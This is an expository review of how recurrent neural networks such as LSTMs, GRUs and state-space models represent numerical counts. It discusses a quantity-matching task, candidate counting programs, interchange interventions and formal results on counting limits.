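# How recurrent neural networks represent numerical quantities

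## Recurrent networks, numerical tasks, and what counts as a representation of number

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which it updates with each element. The hidden state is the network's only record of what it has read, so a network that learns to produce as many symbols as it has just read must hold something there that functions as a count.

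The designer chooses a recurrent network's size and wiring, but training sets its connection weights, so how the network represents number is an empirical question. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small recurrent networks on number tasks and compared their internal activity with simple counting programs. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extended the comparison to pairs of networks and asked when two networks solve a task in the same way.

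### The recurrence and how the networks learn

Both studies use recurrent networks of the form

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_t)$$

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = g(h_{t+1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the symbol, or token, that the network reads at step $t$, and $h_t$ is the hidden state at that step, which is a vector of 128 numbers in most of these experiments. The function $f$, the recurrent cell, combines the old state and the token into a new state. A second function $g$, a small network without recurrence, turns the new state into a prediction of the next token. The network uses the same $f$ and $g$ at every step. Since $g$ receives only $h_{t+1}$, two histories that lead to exactly the same hidden state produce the same predictions from then on if the same tokens follow.

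The two cells discussed here, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory cell (LSTM), use learned gates to control how much of the old state they keep at each step and how much new information they add. A gate is a set of values between 0 and 1, computed at each step from the current token and the previous state. A value near 1 leaves what it multiplies almost unchanged, and a value near 0 blocks it. The GRU carries one vector from step to step, while the LSTM carries two. Here, "hidden state" means both LSTM vectors together.

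The network is trained to predict the next token. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in a small vocabulary, then receives the actual next token as input, regardless of what it predicted. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, summed over the sequence, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. The loss has no term for quantity, but the network can get better at number because errors in number lead to errors in predicting the next token.

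### The matching task

The central task in this research is to match a quantity. A sequence opens with a start token, followed by between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens, which represent the objects to count. A trigger token then marks the end of the demonstration. The only correct continuation is as many response tokens as there were demonstration tokens, followed by an end token. Grant and colleagues score a trial as correct only if the network predicts every response token and the end token.

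The loss includes the tokens before the trigger, even though much of that part of the sequence is unpredictable. The count still helps predict when the trigger will appear. If all twenty quantities are equally likely, the probability that the trigger follows the $k$-th item is $1/(21-k)$, which rises from one in twenty after the first item to one in two after the nineteenth and certainty after the twentieth. To predict as well as possible, a network therefore has to track how many items have appeared even before it has to match anything.

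The task comes in three forms, which differ only in the tokens.

- In the Multi-Object form, each demonstration token is one of three kinds, drawn at random, and a separate token serves for all responses. The kinds are irrelevant to the answer: a sequence of two different items needs the same two responses as a sequence of two identical ones.
- In the Single-Object form there is one demonstration token and one response token.
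- In the Same-Object form a single token serves for both. The network reads the same symbol while items accumulate and while it works them off, and only the trigger in between separates the two phases.

The Same-Object form removes a cue present in the other two forms, where a token's identity is enough to tell whether it adds an item or removes one. Because the Same-Object form uses the same token for both, the network must also remember whether the trigger has already appeared.

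Grant and colleagues trained networks on the quantities from 1 to 20 except 4, 9, 14 and 17, then tested them on all twenty. They then analysed networks that had reached more than 99 per cent accuracy. Success on the four missing quantities is evidence against the networks having memorised a separate routine for each number, but it does not show whether they can count past 20.

The design comes from experiments with people. Gordon's *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004) reported tests with seven Pirahã, members of a small hunter-gatherer people in the Brazilian Amazon whose language has words for roughly one, roughly two and many. Gordon laid out objects on one side of a stick, and the participant laid out batteries on the other side to match. When the participant had a plain row to copy, accuracy stayed around 75 per cent up to the largest sets. It fell much further when the participant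 saw the array for only a second. In another test, Gordon put nuts into a can, drew them out one by one, and asked after each whether any were left. Performance suffered from the smallest quantities upwards. In the matching tasks, beyond three objects, the standard deviation of the responses stayed near 0.15 of the set size, or about 1.2 for a set of eight. Gordon took this as a sign that the participants were estimating where they could not count exactly.

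Others have contested the result. Frank and Gibson (2008) retested Pirahã speakers on Gordon's matching tasks and found that they matched large sets perfectly, although their language has no exact word even for "one". Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues, in *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, describe the Pirahã as able to match one to one but prone to errors in harder tasks. Da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026) review the debate in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* and point out that it is still unresolved how much is due to language, to culture and to the particular test.

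Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, avoided comparing cultures by testing 30 adults from one people, the Tsimane' of Bolivia. The Tsimane' language has words for numbers up to 100, according to MIT News' *Study suggests words are needed to think about numbers*, but its speakers differ widely in how far they can count. In a matching task, participants switched from exact to approximate answers at or before the end of their own count list. Grant and colleagues set their upper limit of 20 items to match this study, but the match is loose, since the better counters became less accurate at 28 pebbles, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the “Cognitive Technology” of Number Words*.

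When a participant copies a row of batteries, the row stays on the table. A recurrent network cannot return to earlier inputs, so the human tests closest to its situation are those in which participants can no longer see or hear the items when they respond, such as the nuts in the can. da Silva Sinha and colleagues used another such test. They played recordings of 1 to 20 knocks to twelve speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language with exactly twenty number words, and then asked them to lay out a block for each knock. Across the non-verbal tasks, the Awetý speakers did about as well as speakers of Brazilian Portuguese. A network that solves the matching task shows that some learning system can match quantities exactly without number words. But it is weak evidence about what people can do without them, because the network learns only from a large number of correct examples.

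### Two programs that solve it

Grant and colleagues wrote out two short programs that are the main hypotheses about how networks solve the matching task. Each program keeps a Phase variable, which is 0 during the demonstration and becomes 1 at the trigger.

Up-Down keeps one number, the Count. It adds 1 for every item and subtracts 1 for every response, and it ends the sequence when the Count is 0 in the response phase. Up-Up keeps two numbers. The Demo Count goes up with every item, the Resp Count goes up with every response, and the program ends the sequence when the two are equal in the response phase. For three items, the two programs run as follows.

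| Token read | Phase | Up-Down: Count | Up-Up: Demo Count | Up-Up: Resp Count | Next token from either program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | item |
| item | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | item |
| item | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | item |
| item | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | item |
| trigger | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | response |
| response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | response |
| response | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | response |
| response | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | end |

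After the third item, both programs predict a fourth because they cannot predict the trigger, which comes from outside and overrides their prediction. The trigger switches the Phase but doesn't change the numbers. The Up-Down program then decreases the Count from 3 to 0, while the Up-Up program keeps the 3 fixed and increases a second number towards it. The last column is the same for both programs throughout, so we cannot distinguish them by their outputs.

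Up-Down and Up-Up do differ in what they store. Two responses are still due after the first response to the three-item sequence in the table, and also after the trigger in a two-item sequence. Up-Down holds a Count of 2 in both cases. Up-Up holds 3 and 1 in the first case and 2 and 0 in the second, so it preserves the original size of the set, which the rest of the task doesn't require. Over all sets of 1 to 20 items, Up-Down goes through 21 values of the Count in the response phase, and Up-Up goes through 230 pairs of values.

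That difference also makes the programs testable. Changing Up-Down's Count to 5 after the first response in the table leads to five more responses, while changing Up-Up's Demo Count to 5 at the same point leads to four, because the program has already made one. Interchange interventions can make this kind of change in a network by replacing part of one hidden state with the same part from another run.

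Neither program specifies every detail. Up-Down could, for example, add 1 and then subtract it at every step without affecting the result, and there are infinitely many such variants. Grant and colleagues do not try to distinguish between programs that have the same causal structure. A trained network also does not have to follow either program. Its hidden state consists of continuous values, and gradually adjusting its weights might produce an approximation of one of the programs, or something that no simple program describes.

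### Decodable, used, shared

Saying that a network "represents" a number can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

The weakest sense in which a network can represent a number is that the number is decodable, meaning that an outside observer can recover it from the hidden state with a simple formula. To test this, the observer collects hidden states from many sequences, notes the true count for each, fits a weighted sum of the units to predict the count, and checks the predictions on new sequences. Accurate predictions show that the information is available to the observer.

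A stronger claim is that the network uses the count an observer can read from its hidden state. One can test this by changing the part of the hidden state that appears to carry the count. If the network relies on that part, then switching it from its value for 3 to its value for 7, while leaving everything else the same, should make the network behave as it does when the count is 7.

An observer may be able to read the count from a unit that has no effect on the network's output. In an invented example, a network solves the matching task with perfect accuracy, and two of its units, $a$ and $b$, each go up by 1 with every item and down by 1 with every response. After the trigger, the network ends the sequence when $a$ reaches 0. Unit $b$'s only outgoing connection with nonzero weight is to itself. An observer can recover the count from $b$ without error, but if $b$ is set to 7 when three responses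 are due, the network still makes three responses, whereas it makes seven if $a$ is set to 7.

The observer could not have learned this by decoding more carefully. Since $a$ and $b$ are always equal in normal running, any weighted sum $w_a a + w_b b$ with $w_a + w_b = 1$ gives the count perfectly. Unit $b$ lies entirely in what Grant calls the behavioural null space, the directions in which a hidden state can move without changing behaviour.

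Trained networks are less clear-cut. In an LSTM with 20 units, Grant and colleagues found two whose activity followed the count closely enough to see by eye. When they transferred the values of both units from one sequence to another, the network behaved according to the transferred count in only 39.9 per cent of cases. The failures showed no consistent pattern and were not near misses, such as stopping one response early. This rules out the natural reading of the activity plot, that these two units are the counter. They may well carry part of a count that the network spreads over many units, so the result does not show that they are idle, as $b$ is in the invented network.

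The strongest of the three claims is that two networks share a representation, meaning that they use the number in the same format. Two networks can each use a number without sharing a format. If one network works like Up-Down and another like Up-Up, both depend on numbers, but during the response phase the first has no separate quantity that corresponds to the second's Demo Count. Two networks that both follow Up-Down may still keep the Count on different units, at different scales, or running in opposite directions. Some of these differences are superficial, like the choice of memory address in a computer program, so any workable notion of "the same format" has to allow for a translation between the two hidden states. Grant requires the translation to be invertible and to be tested at least partly by what the receiving network then does. It is harder to decide how much freedom to allow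 the translation, since a flexible enough one might supply structure that neither network has.

### Why number

Number suits these questions because the experimenter knows the exact correct value at every step and can predict precisely what an intervention should do. If an intervention changes the count from 3 to 7, the network should produce seven responses and then the end token. Such predictions are less precise for a concept with vague boundaries, such as politeness.

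The other advantage of the matching task is that no token names the quantity. The network reads items one at a time and must construct for itself any value that stands for their total. By contrast, *Modelling the development of counting with memory-augmented neural networks* (Dulberg, Webb and Cohen, 2021) describes a model that learned to pick out a requested number of objects. That model received the request as a vector with a separate position for each number, along with a running count from a pretrained module, so a "seven" found inside it may just be a copy of the "seven" in its input.

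This leaves open whether the recurrent networks count items or steps since the start token, because the two numbers are equal until the trigger arrives. To separate them, Grant and colleagues inserted blank tokens among the items, with a probability of 0.2 at each position, when they trained some of their transformers, which are networks that can look back over all earlier tokens at every step. They trained their recurrent networks without the blank tokens.

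## What a correct network must store and what each type of cell can store

Up-Down and Up-Up are hypotheses about what a network might have learned, but the task alone determines part of what its hidden state must contain. If a network is in the same hidden state after two histories, it makes the same predictions for any shared continuation. When the task requires different outputs at some point in that continuation, at least one prediction will be wrong. A correct network must therefore be in different states after any two histories that some shared continuation can distinguish. In automata theory, this reasoning leads to the Myhill–Nerode theorem: if all strings that no continuation can distinguish are grouped together, the smallest machine for the task has exactly one state per group.

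### The states that matching requires

A correct network must distinguish 21 states before the trigger and 21 after it, one for each count from 0 to 20 in each phase. For example, the network's best predictions after three items and after five are almost identical, with a 1/18 chance of the trigger in the first case and 1/16 in the second. But if the trigger and three responses follow, the network must predict the end token in the first case and a fourth response in the second, so its hidden states must have differed before the trigger. The same argument applies to every pair of counts in both the demonstration and response phases, because unequal counts run out at different times. States in the two phases must also differ from each other, since the trigger can follow an item but never a response.

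A network needs to separate the phases to make correct predictions before the trigger. The training loss includes these predictions, but the accuracy score of Grant and colleagues leaves them out. A network with only 21 states could therefore get a perfect score on the Multi-Object form even though all its predictions during the demonstration were wrong. It would add 1 for an item, subtract 1 for a response, ignore the trigger, and predict the end token at 0 and a response at every other count.

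A correct network needs at least 42 states but can have more. In the Multi-Object form, five items can appear in 243 different sequences. These could all lead to the same state, but also storing the order of the three kinds of item does not cause errors. Up-Up similarly has 230 pairs of values in the response phase, where 21 states would be enough.

The argument determines the number of states but not their positions or the minimum distance between them. The 42 states could be equally spaced points on a line, points around a circle, combinations of six binary digits, or 42 units that switch on one at a time. A single real-valued unit could hold all 42 within an interval of length one millionth, but $g$ would then need very large weights to separate them, and small rounding errors could merge them.

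*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses the same reasoning to show that a simplified counter machine cannot recognize palindromes with a marked midpoint. The machine has $|Q|$ control states and $k$ counters, each of which can go up by 1, go down by 1, stay the same or reset to zero at each symbol. After $n$ symbols it can be in at most $|Q|(2n+1)^k$ configurations. For large $n$, this is fewer than the $2^n$ strings of length $n$ over a two-letter alphabet, so two different strings must leave the machine in the same configuration. If each is then followed by the midpoint marker and the reverse of the first string, the machine must give the same answer for both, although only one is a palindrome. Matching up to $N$ items needs only $2(N+1)$ states, which one counter and a record of the phase can provide.

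The counts in Grant and colleagues' experiments go no higher than 20, so impossibility results about unlimited counting do not directly apply to them. A simple recurrent network with enough units can implement any finite-state machine, and GRUs and LSTMs can do whatever a simple cell can if their gates stay fixed at 0 or 1. Each type of cell can therefore solve the task in principle, but they differ in how simple the solution is and in how they behave on counts above 20.

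### The cell equations

In the equations below, $W$, $U$ and $b$ are learned weights, $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ squashes it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\circ$ multiplies two vectors unit by unit. The simple recurrent cell, or Elman network, has a single equation:

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(W x_t + U h_t + b)$$

The GRU computes two gates, $z$ and $r$, and a candidate state $\tilde h$:

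$$z = \sigma(W^z x_t + U^z h_t + b^z), \qquad r = \sigma(W^r x_t + U^r h_t + b^r)$$

$$\tilde h = \tanh(W^h x_t + U^h (r \circ h_t) + b^h)$$

$$h_{t+1} = z \circ h_t + (1 - z) \circ \tilde h$$

Each unit's new value is a weighted average of its old value and the candidate, where $z$ is the weight on the old value. (Some authors swap $z$ and $1-z$.) A unit that starts between −1 and 1 always stays in that range, because both values in the average lie within it.

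The LSTM has a forget gate $\varphi$ (usually written $f$, which here already stands for the whole cell), an input gate $i$ and an output gate $o$:

$$\varphi = \sigma(W^\varphi x_t + U^\varphi h_t + b^\varphi), \quad i = \sigma(W^i x_t + U^i h_t + b^i), \quad o = \sigma(W^o x_t + U^o h_t + b^o)$$

$$\tilde c = \tanh(W^c x_t + U^c h_t + b^c)$$

$$c_{t+1} = \varphi \circ c_t + i \circ \tilde c, \qquad h_{t+1} = o \circ \tanh(c_{t+1})$$

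In these equations, the LSTM has two state vectors, $h$ and $c$. Unlike in the GRU, $\varphi$ and $i$ are independent, so both can be 1 at once, in which case the cell keeps all of the old value and adds all of the new one. Weiss and colleagues note that an LSTM with its gates tied so that $i = 1 - \varphi$ can no longer count without limit on a single unit.

### Adding one, exactly or nearly

Any unit of $c$ can serve as a counter. It goes up by exactly 1 for each item when $\varphi$, $i$ and $\tilde c$ are all 1, and down by exactly 1 for each response when $\tilde c$ is −1 instead. It keeps its value through the trigger when $\varphi$ is 1 and $i$ is 0. These values are all at the ends of their ranges, so a network can reach them with large weights that don't need precise tuning. In ideal arithmetic $\sigma$ only approaches 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic it rounds to exactly 1 for inputs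 above about 17, and $\tanh$ does the same above about 9.

The rest of the network receives the counter as $\tanh(c)$, which clearly distinguishes zero from other values but flattens large ones, so $\tanh 5$ and $\tanh 6$ differ by less than 0.0001. Weiss and colleagues conclude that such an LSTM can reliably compare a counter with zero but cannot reliably compare two counters with each other. Up-Down ends with a comparison with zero and Up-Up with a comparison between two counts, so Up-Down should be easier to implement for an LSTM that counts in steps of 1. This argument is weaker for smaller steps, because at 0.05 per item a count of 20 brings the unit only to 1, where $\tanh$ is still steep.

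If the forget gate is at 0.99 instead of 1, the counter loses 1% of its value at every step. After $n$ increments it holds $100(1 - 0.99^n)$, which is 63.4 after 100 items. When the network counts down, this loss adds to the decrements, so the counter reaches zero after about 49 of them and the network stops at roughly half the correct number. The error also matters within the range of the experiments. After 20 items the counter holds 18.2, and it crosses zero on the seventeenth response rather than the twentieth.

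But a network can compensate for the leak over a limited range. Suppose the forget gate stays at 0.99 for items and responses, the counter holds its value at the trigger, each response subtracts 0.81 instead of 1, and $g$ predicts the end token once the counter is below 0.93 in the response phase. This network produces the right number of responses for every quantity from 1 to 20, but stops one response early at 21. A network can therefore score perfectly on the trained range with a unit that never adds or subtracts the same amount twice in a row.

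A GRU unit can store fewer distinct counts. If it starts at 0 and every item moves it towards 1 with $z = 0.95$, it holds $1 - 0.95^n$ after $n$ items. The first item moves it by 0.05, the twentieth by 0.019 and the hundredth by 0.0003. $g$ can separate the first 20 values, but the values for 150 and 200 items differ by less than 0.0005, and before the 300th item the steps become smaller than the spacing of 32-bit numbers near 1.

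Counting down is harder for this unit. If each response pulls it towards −1 with the same gate, it falls from 0.64 to zero in about ten responses instead of 20. To retrace its upward steps, it would have to multiply its distance from 1 by 1/0.95 each time, and no setting of $z$ can do that if the candidate is fixed. Weiss and colleagues similarly argue that a unit that shrinks by a constant factor at each symbol would need a second counter to count down. A GRU with a second counter would look more like Up-Up than Up-Down. GRUs have other options, though, because the candidate $\tilde h$ can depend on the old state.

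The simple cell relies entirely on that kind of dependence. If one of its units has a weight of 1 on its old value $h$ and receives an input of 0.01 per item, its new value is $\tanh(h + 0.01)$. Near zero, $\tanh$ is almost a straight line, so the steps are nearly equal, falling from 0.0100 for the first item to 0.0078 for the twentieth. Further from zero, $\tanh$ cancels more of each input, and the unit's value cannot exceed 0.305.

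| Items read | LSTM unit, forget gate 1 | LSTM unit, forget gate 0.99 | GRU unit, $z = 0.95$ | Simple unit, push 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.90 | 0.226 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 20 | 18.21 | 0.642 | 0.187 |
| 100 | 100 | 63.40 | 0.994 | 0.305 |

### Counting without a limit

Weiss and colleagues use these differences to classify cells, assuming that the network updates once per token and has finite precision. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) adopts the same notion of precision and defines it explicitly. A value may have any number of binary digits before the point, but only a fixed number $p$ after it. A unit confined between −1 and 1 then has at most $2^{p+1}+1$ possible values, so a network of GRU or simple units has finitely many states and cannot match sets of unlimited size. An LSTM unit has no upper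 limit, so an LSTM can do everything that a simplified counter machine can. So can a simple cell that uses the function $\max(0, \cdot)$, known as ReLU, in place of $\tanh$. It uses two units per counter, one that grows with each increment and one with each decrement, and compares them.

On real hardware, finite precision limits how high a counter can go. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) gives the example that $1 + 2^{24}$ rounds to $2^{24}$ in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, so a counter that moves in steps of 1 gets stuck at 16,777,216. Every recurrent network with a fixed total number of bits is a finite-state machine, and the LSTM's advantage is its larger range, which is still far greater than the few hundred steps of the GRU unit above.

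*A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (Ackerman and Cybenko, 2020) summarises work by William Merrill that reached a similar ranking by a different idealisation. Merrill multiplies all of a network's weights by $N$ and lets $N$ grow without limit, so each gate becomes fully open or fully closed. In that limit, GRUs and simple cells accept exactly the regular languages, those a finite-state machine can recognise. LSTMs accept at least the languages of the simplified counter machine and at most those of a more general one. The limit excludes any solution that depends on intermediate gate values, such as the GRU unit with $z = 0.95$. Training can produce such solutions, according to Ackerman and Cybenko, but the networks failed on the tested problems when a little noise disturbed their activations during training.

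Several bounded units could together hold a count in binary, with a positive value for the digit 1 and a negative value for 0. A few dozen of them would cover any quantity that matters. Weiss and colleagues prove that a single-layer simple recurrent cell cannot count both up and down this way with three or more digits. In a three-digit counter, going up from 1 gives 010 and going down gives 000, so the unit for the middle digit must receive a positive input with the "up" token and a negative input with the "down" token. Going up from 3 gives 100 and going down gives 010, so there the signs must be reversed. But the old state contributes the same amount to the input whichever token arrives. The difference between the two inputs therefore depends only on the tokens and is the same at every count, so it cannot be positive at 1 and negative at 3.

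This proof assumes that each digit is the sign of one particular unit, but it assumes nothing about precision or saturation and holds however many other units the network has. A companion proof, that the cell cannot even count upwards in binary, is weaker because it holds only when the digits make up the entire hidden state. Neither result covers GRUs, whose gates multiply the old state, and neither rules out codes that spread the count over many units in some other way.

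### What the trained cells looked like

Weiss and colleagues also trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units on two formal languages. The first, $a^n b^n$, consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, which is close to the matching task without a trigger. The second, $a^n b^n c^n$, adds the same number of c's and requires two counters, one that goes up on a's and down on b's and another that goes up on b's and down on c's. They trained the networks on values of $n$ up to 100 for the first language and 50 for the second.

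They then plotted the activity of every unit over long strings. In the LSTM trained on $a^n b^n$, the activity of some units climbs steadily through 1,000 a's and falls through the 1,000 b's that follow. In the LSTM trained on $a^n b^n c^n$, two units follow the two counters just described. The GRU plots are much harder to interpret. Some units in the $a^n b^n$ GRU may count over a limited range, but their activity becomes erratic at around the 1,750th symbol, long after the network starts misclassifying strings.

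The outputs agree with the plots. On random test strings, the LSTMs scored 100 per cent on the first language and 98.6 per cent on the second, while the GRUs scored 87.0 and 86.9 per cent. The GRU trained on $a^n b^n$ accepted strings with one b too many from $n = 39$, well inside its training range, while the LSTM was reliable up to 256. Beyond that, the LSTM rejected correct strings and accepted those with one extra b. Weiss and colleagues attribute this to gates that do not fully saturate, and give the example of a counter that rises by 0.99 and falls by 0.98. After 98 rises and 98 falls, it still holds 0.98, which is exactly enough for one more b.

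The plots are good evidence that these LSTMs had a unit that tracked the count. They are weaker evidence that the networks relied on it, because Weiss and colleagues did not test this by changing any unit's value. Grant and colleagues changed the values of two LSTM units that looked just as convincing, and most of their interventions failed. We can also infer little from the difference between the GRU and LSTM plots about what a GRU with 128 units will learn when it has to count only to 20.

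### Conditions for exact counting

For the smallest networks, we know exactly which weights are needed to count correctly. In *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023) study a single linear unit with recurrent weight $U$. The unit starts at 0, adds $a$ for each opening bracket and $b$ for each closing one, and should be at 0 exactly when the string has equal numbers of each, in any order. They prove that the unit meets this requirement if and only if $U = 1$ and $a = -b$.

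A few short strings are enough to force the conditions. The string "()" must end at 0, so $b = -Ua$. Both "(())" and "()()" must end at 0 too:

$$b + Ub + U^2a + U^3a = 0, \qquad b + Ua + U^2b + U^3a = 0$$

Subtracting one equation from the other and dividing by $U$ leaves $b - a = U(b - a)$. Either $U = 1$, and then $a = -b$, or $a = b$, and then $U = -1$. In the second case, "((" would also end at 0, which is wrong.

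A single ReLU unit cannot go below zero, so it does not count closing brackets that have nothing to close. *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs* (El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues, 2023) proves that the unit counts correctly under this convention if and only if $U = 1$, $a = -b$ and $a > 0$. If $U$ lies between −1 and 1, the unit's value after $n$ opening and $n-1$ closing brackets should still be above zero, but it tends to zero or below as $n$ grows. If $U$ is greater than 1, the contribution of earlier brackets grows, and equal numbers of opening and closing brackets eventually leave a nonzero value.

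Both theorems assume that states are real-valued and never rounded, that the network starts at 0, and that it accepts only when its output is exactly 0. The ReLU proof also requires the network to handle strings of every length. The leaky LSTM counter with the 0.93 threshold does not contradict the theorems, because it uses a different stopping rule and works only over a limited range. For a network that only has to count to 20, $U = 1$ is sufficient but not necessary, so one cannot infer exact weights from perfect behaviour.

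Training did not produce exact weights even in these tiny networks. The linear units came closer to the conditions as the training strings grew from two to eight symbols, but in general did not meet them. For the ReLU unit, El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues measured the training loss at small steps around the exact solution. The exact weights processed the most symbols of long strings before making an error, but other nearby weights had lower loss under both loss functions tested. Networks that started with exact weights moved away from them during training. This result helps explain why larger networks also miscount on long sequences, as El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) found for LSTMs in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, but it does not necessarily apply to them. The ReLU experiments used one unit and a yes-or-no label at each step, whereas networks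 trained on the matching task have many units and predict the next token.

### Linear recurrent and state-space models

Many newer recurrent models drop the nonlinearity from the state update, which makes it possible to process a whole training sequence in parallel. State-space models such as Mamba belong to this family. In the general form that Sarrof and colleagues analyse, each layer computes

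$$h_{t+1} = A(x_t) \circ h_t + B(x_t)$$

where the gate $A$ and the increment $B$ depend on the layer's current input but not on its old state. With $A = 1$ and $B = \pm 1$, this is the LSTM's exact counter again, and Sarrof and colleagues report that such models can implement counters under the precision assumption they share with Weiss and colleagues. Adding and subtracting 1 therefore needs neither $\tanh$ nor a gate that responds to the state.

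These models are weak at counting that wraps around. In Mamba and similar models, $A$ is never negative, and Sarrof and colleagues prove that at finite precision such a model cannot tell whether a string of arbitrary length has an even number of 1s. On a long run of 1s, the layer's output settles towards a fixed value and no longer shows whether the number is odd or even. A gate of −1 for every 1 would solve the problem by changing the state's sign each time. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) summarises related results by Grazzi and colleagues for linear networks that update the state with a full matrix. At finite precision, these networks cannot track odd and even if the matrix's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches the state) are all positive. Counting modulo 3 requires matrices that are not triangular.

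Nowak and colleagues show that these limits depend on the computer's arithmetic. With floating-point numbers and non-negative gates, a state-space model of this kind cannot count modulo any even number. With unsigned integers, which return to 0 when they overflow, the same architecture can count modulo every even number, because the arithmetic supplies the cycle. These results concern whether suitable weights exist and don't establish whether training would find them.

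According to *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026), a state-space model with fixed precision can compare a count with a constant, but recognising $a^n b^n$ for every $n$ takes precision that grows with the length of the string, though logarithmic growth is enough. This agrees with the minimal-state argument, since a count between 0 and $N$ takes about $\log_2 N$ binary digits, or five for a limit of 20.

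A given architecture can still need more memory than a task's number of states suggests. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) constructs a machine with $B$ states. Although $\log_2 B$ bits are enough to label the states, a recurrent model that makes one affine update (a linear map plus a constant) per symbol can reproduce the machine only if its memory grows in proportion to $B$. The matching counter is a different machine, which a single linear unit can run with enough precision. For quantities up to 20, neither the newer theory for linear models nor the older theory for GRUs rules out a stored count, so only measurements on trained networks can show which code they use.

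## Number in the activity of trained networks

The simplest way to find out how a trained network encodes a count is to run it on many sequences, record its hidden state at every step and look for a pattern that follows the count. Researchers have done this since the 1990s and have found oscillations, straight lines and circles. Because recording does not change the network, it can show that a count is decodable but not that the network uses it. Other quantities also often rise along with the count, especially the number of steps since the sequence began, so a pattern that seems to follow the count may actually follow one of them.

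### Early networks that counted by oscillating

Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained 20 simple recurrent networks with two hidden units each to predict the next symbol in strings of the form $a^n b^n$, with $n$ up to 11. After two million training symbols, four networks handled strings up to $n = 12$ and one reached $n = 18$. After three million, none got past $n = 11$, and many had gone back to predicting the symbol they had just read.

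Wiles and Elman expected to find a unit that climbed with each a. In the network that reached 18, both units oscillated instead. One unit is enough to explain how this can happen. During a run of identical symbols the input is constant, so the unit's next value depends only on its old one:

$$h_{t+1} = \sigma(w h_t + b)$$

If $w$ is negative, a high value leads to a low one and a low value to a high one, so the unit jumps back and forth across a fixed point $h^*$, the value that the equation leaves unchanged. Close to $h^*$, each step multiplies the distance from it by $s = w h^*(1-h^*)$. The jumps shrink if $s$ is between −1 and 0 and grow if $s$ is below −1.

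In the trained network, one unit made shrinking jumps during the a's while the other was switched off. At the first b, the first unit switched off and the second made growing jumps until they were large enough for the output to predict a new string. Wiles and Elman compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

As an invented example, suppose the state starts 0.4 from the fixed point and $s$ is −0.5 for a's and −2 for b's. Four a's take the distance to −0.2, 0.1, −0.05 and 0.025, and four b's take it to −0.05, 0.1, −0.2 and back to 0.4. This works for any $n$ as long as the two factors multiply to 1. Long strings require high precision, because the state is about 0.000003 from the fixed point after 17 a's and about half that after 18, so a small error in either factor spoils the count. Wiles and Elman extended the trained network's range to $n = 85$ by adjusting its recurrent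 weights slightly by hand, which fits this account.

They also concluded that nobody could read the exact count from the network's state at a given moment. Taken literally, this cannot be true of the strings the network processed correctly, because it must have been in a different state for each count. In the invented example, the logarithm of the distance from the fixed point gives the count exactly. But a weighted sum of the units' activations would estimate it poorly, so an observer who tried only linear decoding might wrongly conclude that the network held no count.

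Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999) returned to the problem in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*. Rodriguez (2001), in *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, describes their result as a network that counts up and down, and reports other tasks in which simple networks also learned to copy and store a count. According to Rodriguez and Wiles (1998), the earlier network relied on a saddle point when the input changed from a's to b's. A saddle point is a fixed point that attracts the state along one direction and repels it along another. The closer the state is to this point when the b's begin, the more steps it needs to move away, so its distance from the point can represent the count.

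Bodén and Blair trained recurrent networks on simple prediction tasks that require a stack-like memory and found two main types of solution: damped oscillation and spiralling around fixed points.

### Steps of constant and shrinking size

Gated cells produced patterns much closer to those of an ordinary counter. Fun, Bokhnyak and Zuppichini (2018), in *Counting in Language with RNNs*, trained LSTMs and GRUs on $a^n b^n$ with $n$ from 1 to 10. Some of the LSTMs had peephole connections, which feed the previous cell state directly into the gates. Several of the networks had only two units, so their whole state can be plotted directly in two dimensions.

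Fun and colleagues plotted the states of their best LSTM and best GRU on a string with $n = 14$, which both networks handled. The LSTM's cell state moved down by about 0.4 with every a. At the first b it shifted sideways and took one step up, then kept rising with each b until it was back near zero, where the network predicted the end of the string. The GRU also shifted sideways at the first b, but its steps became smaller as the a's accumulated. A GRU unit should behave this way if it moves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to a limit at each step.

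These plots show the best case for each type of cell. The plotted LSTM was one of two peephole networks, out of 20, that still worked when testing stopped at about $n = 100{,}000$. Without those two, the peephole LSTMs reached $n = 18$ on average, compared with 19.25 for ordinary LSTMs, 5.2 for GRUs with two units and 10.55 for GRUs with three. These averages include networks that never learned the training strings and scored zero. The plots therefore show that an LSTM can learn constant steps, but not what a typical LSTM does.

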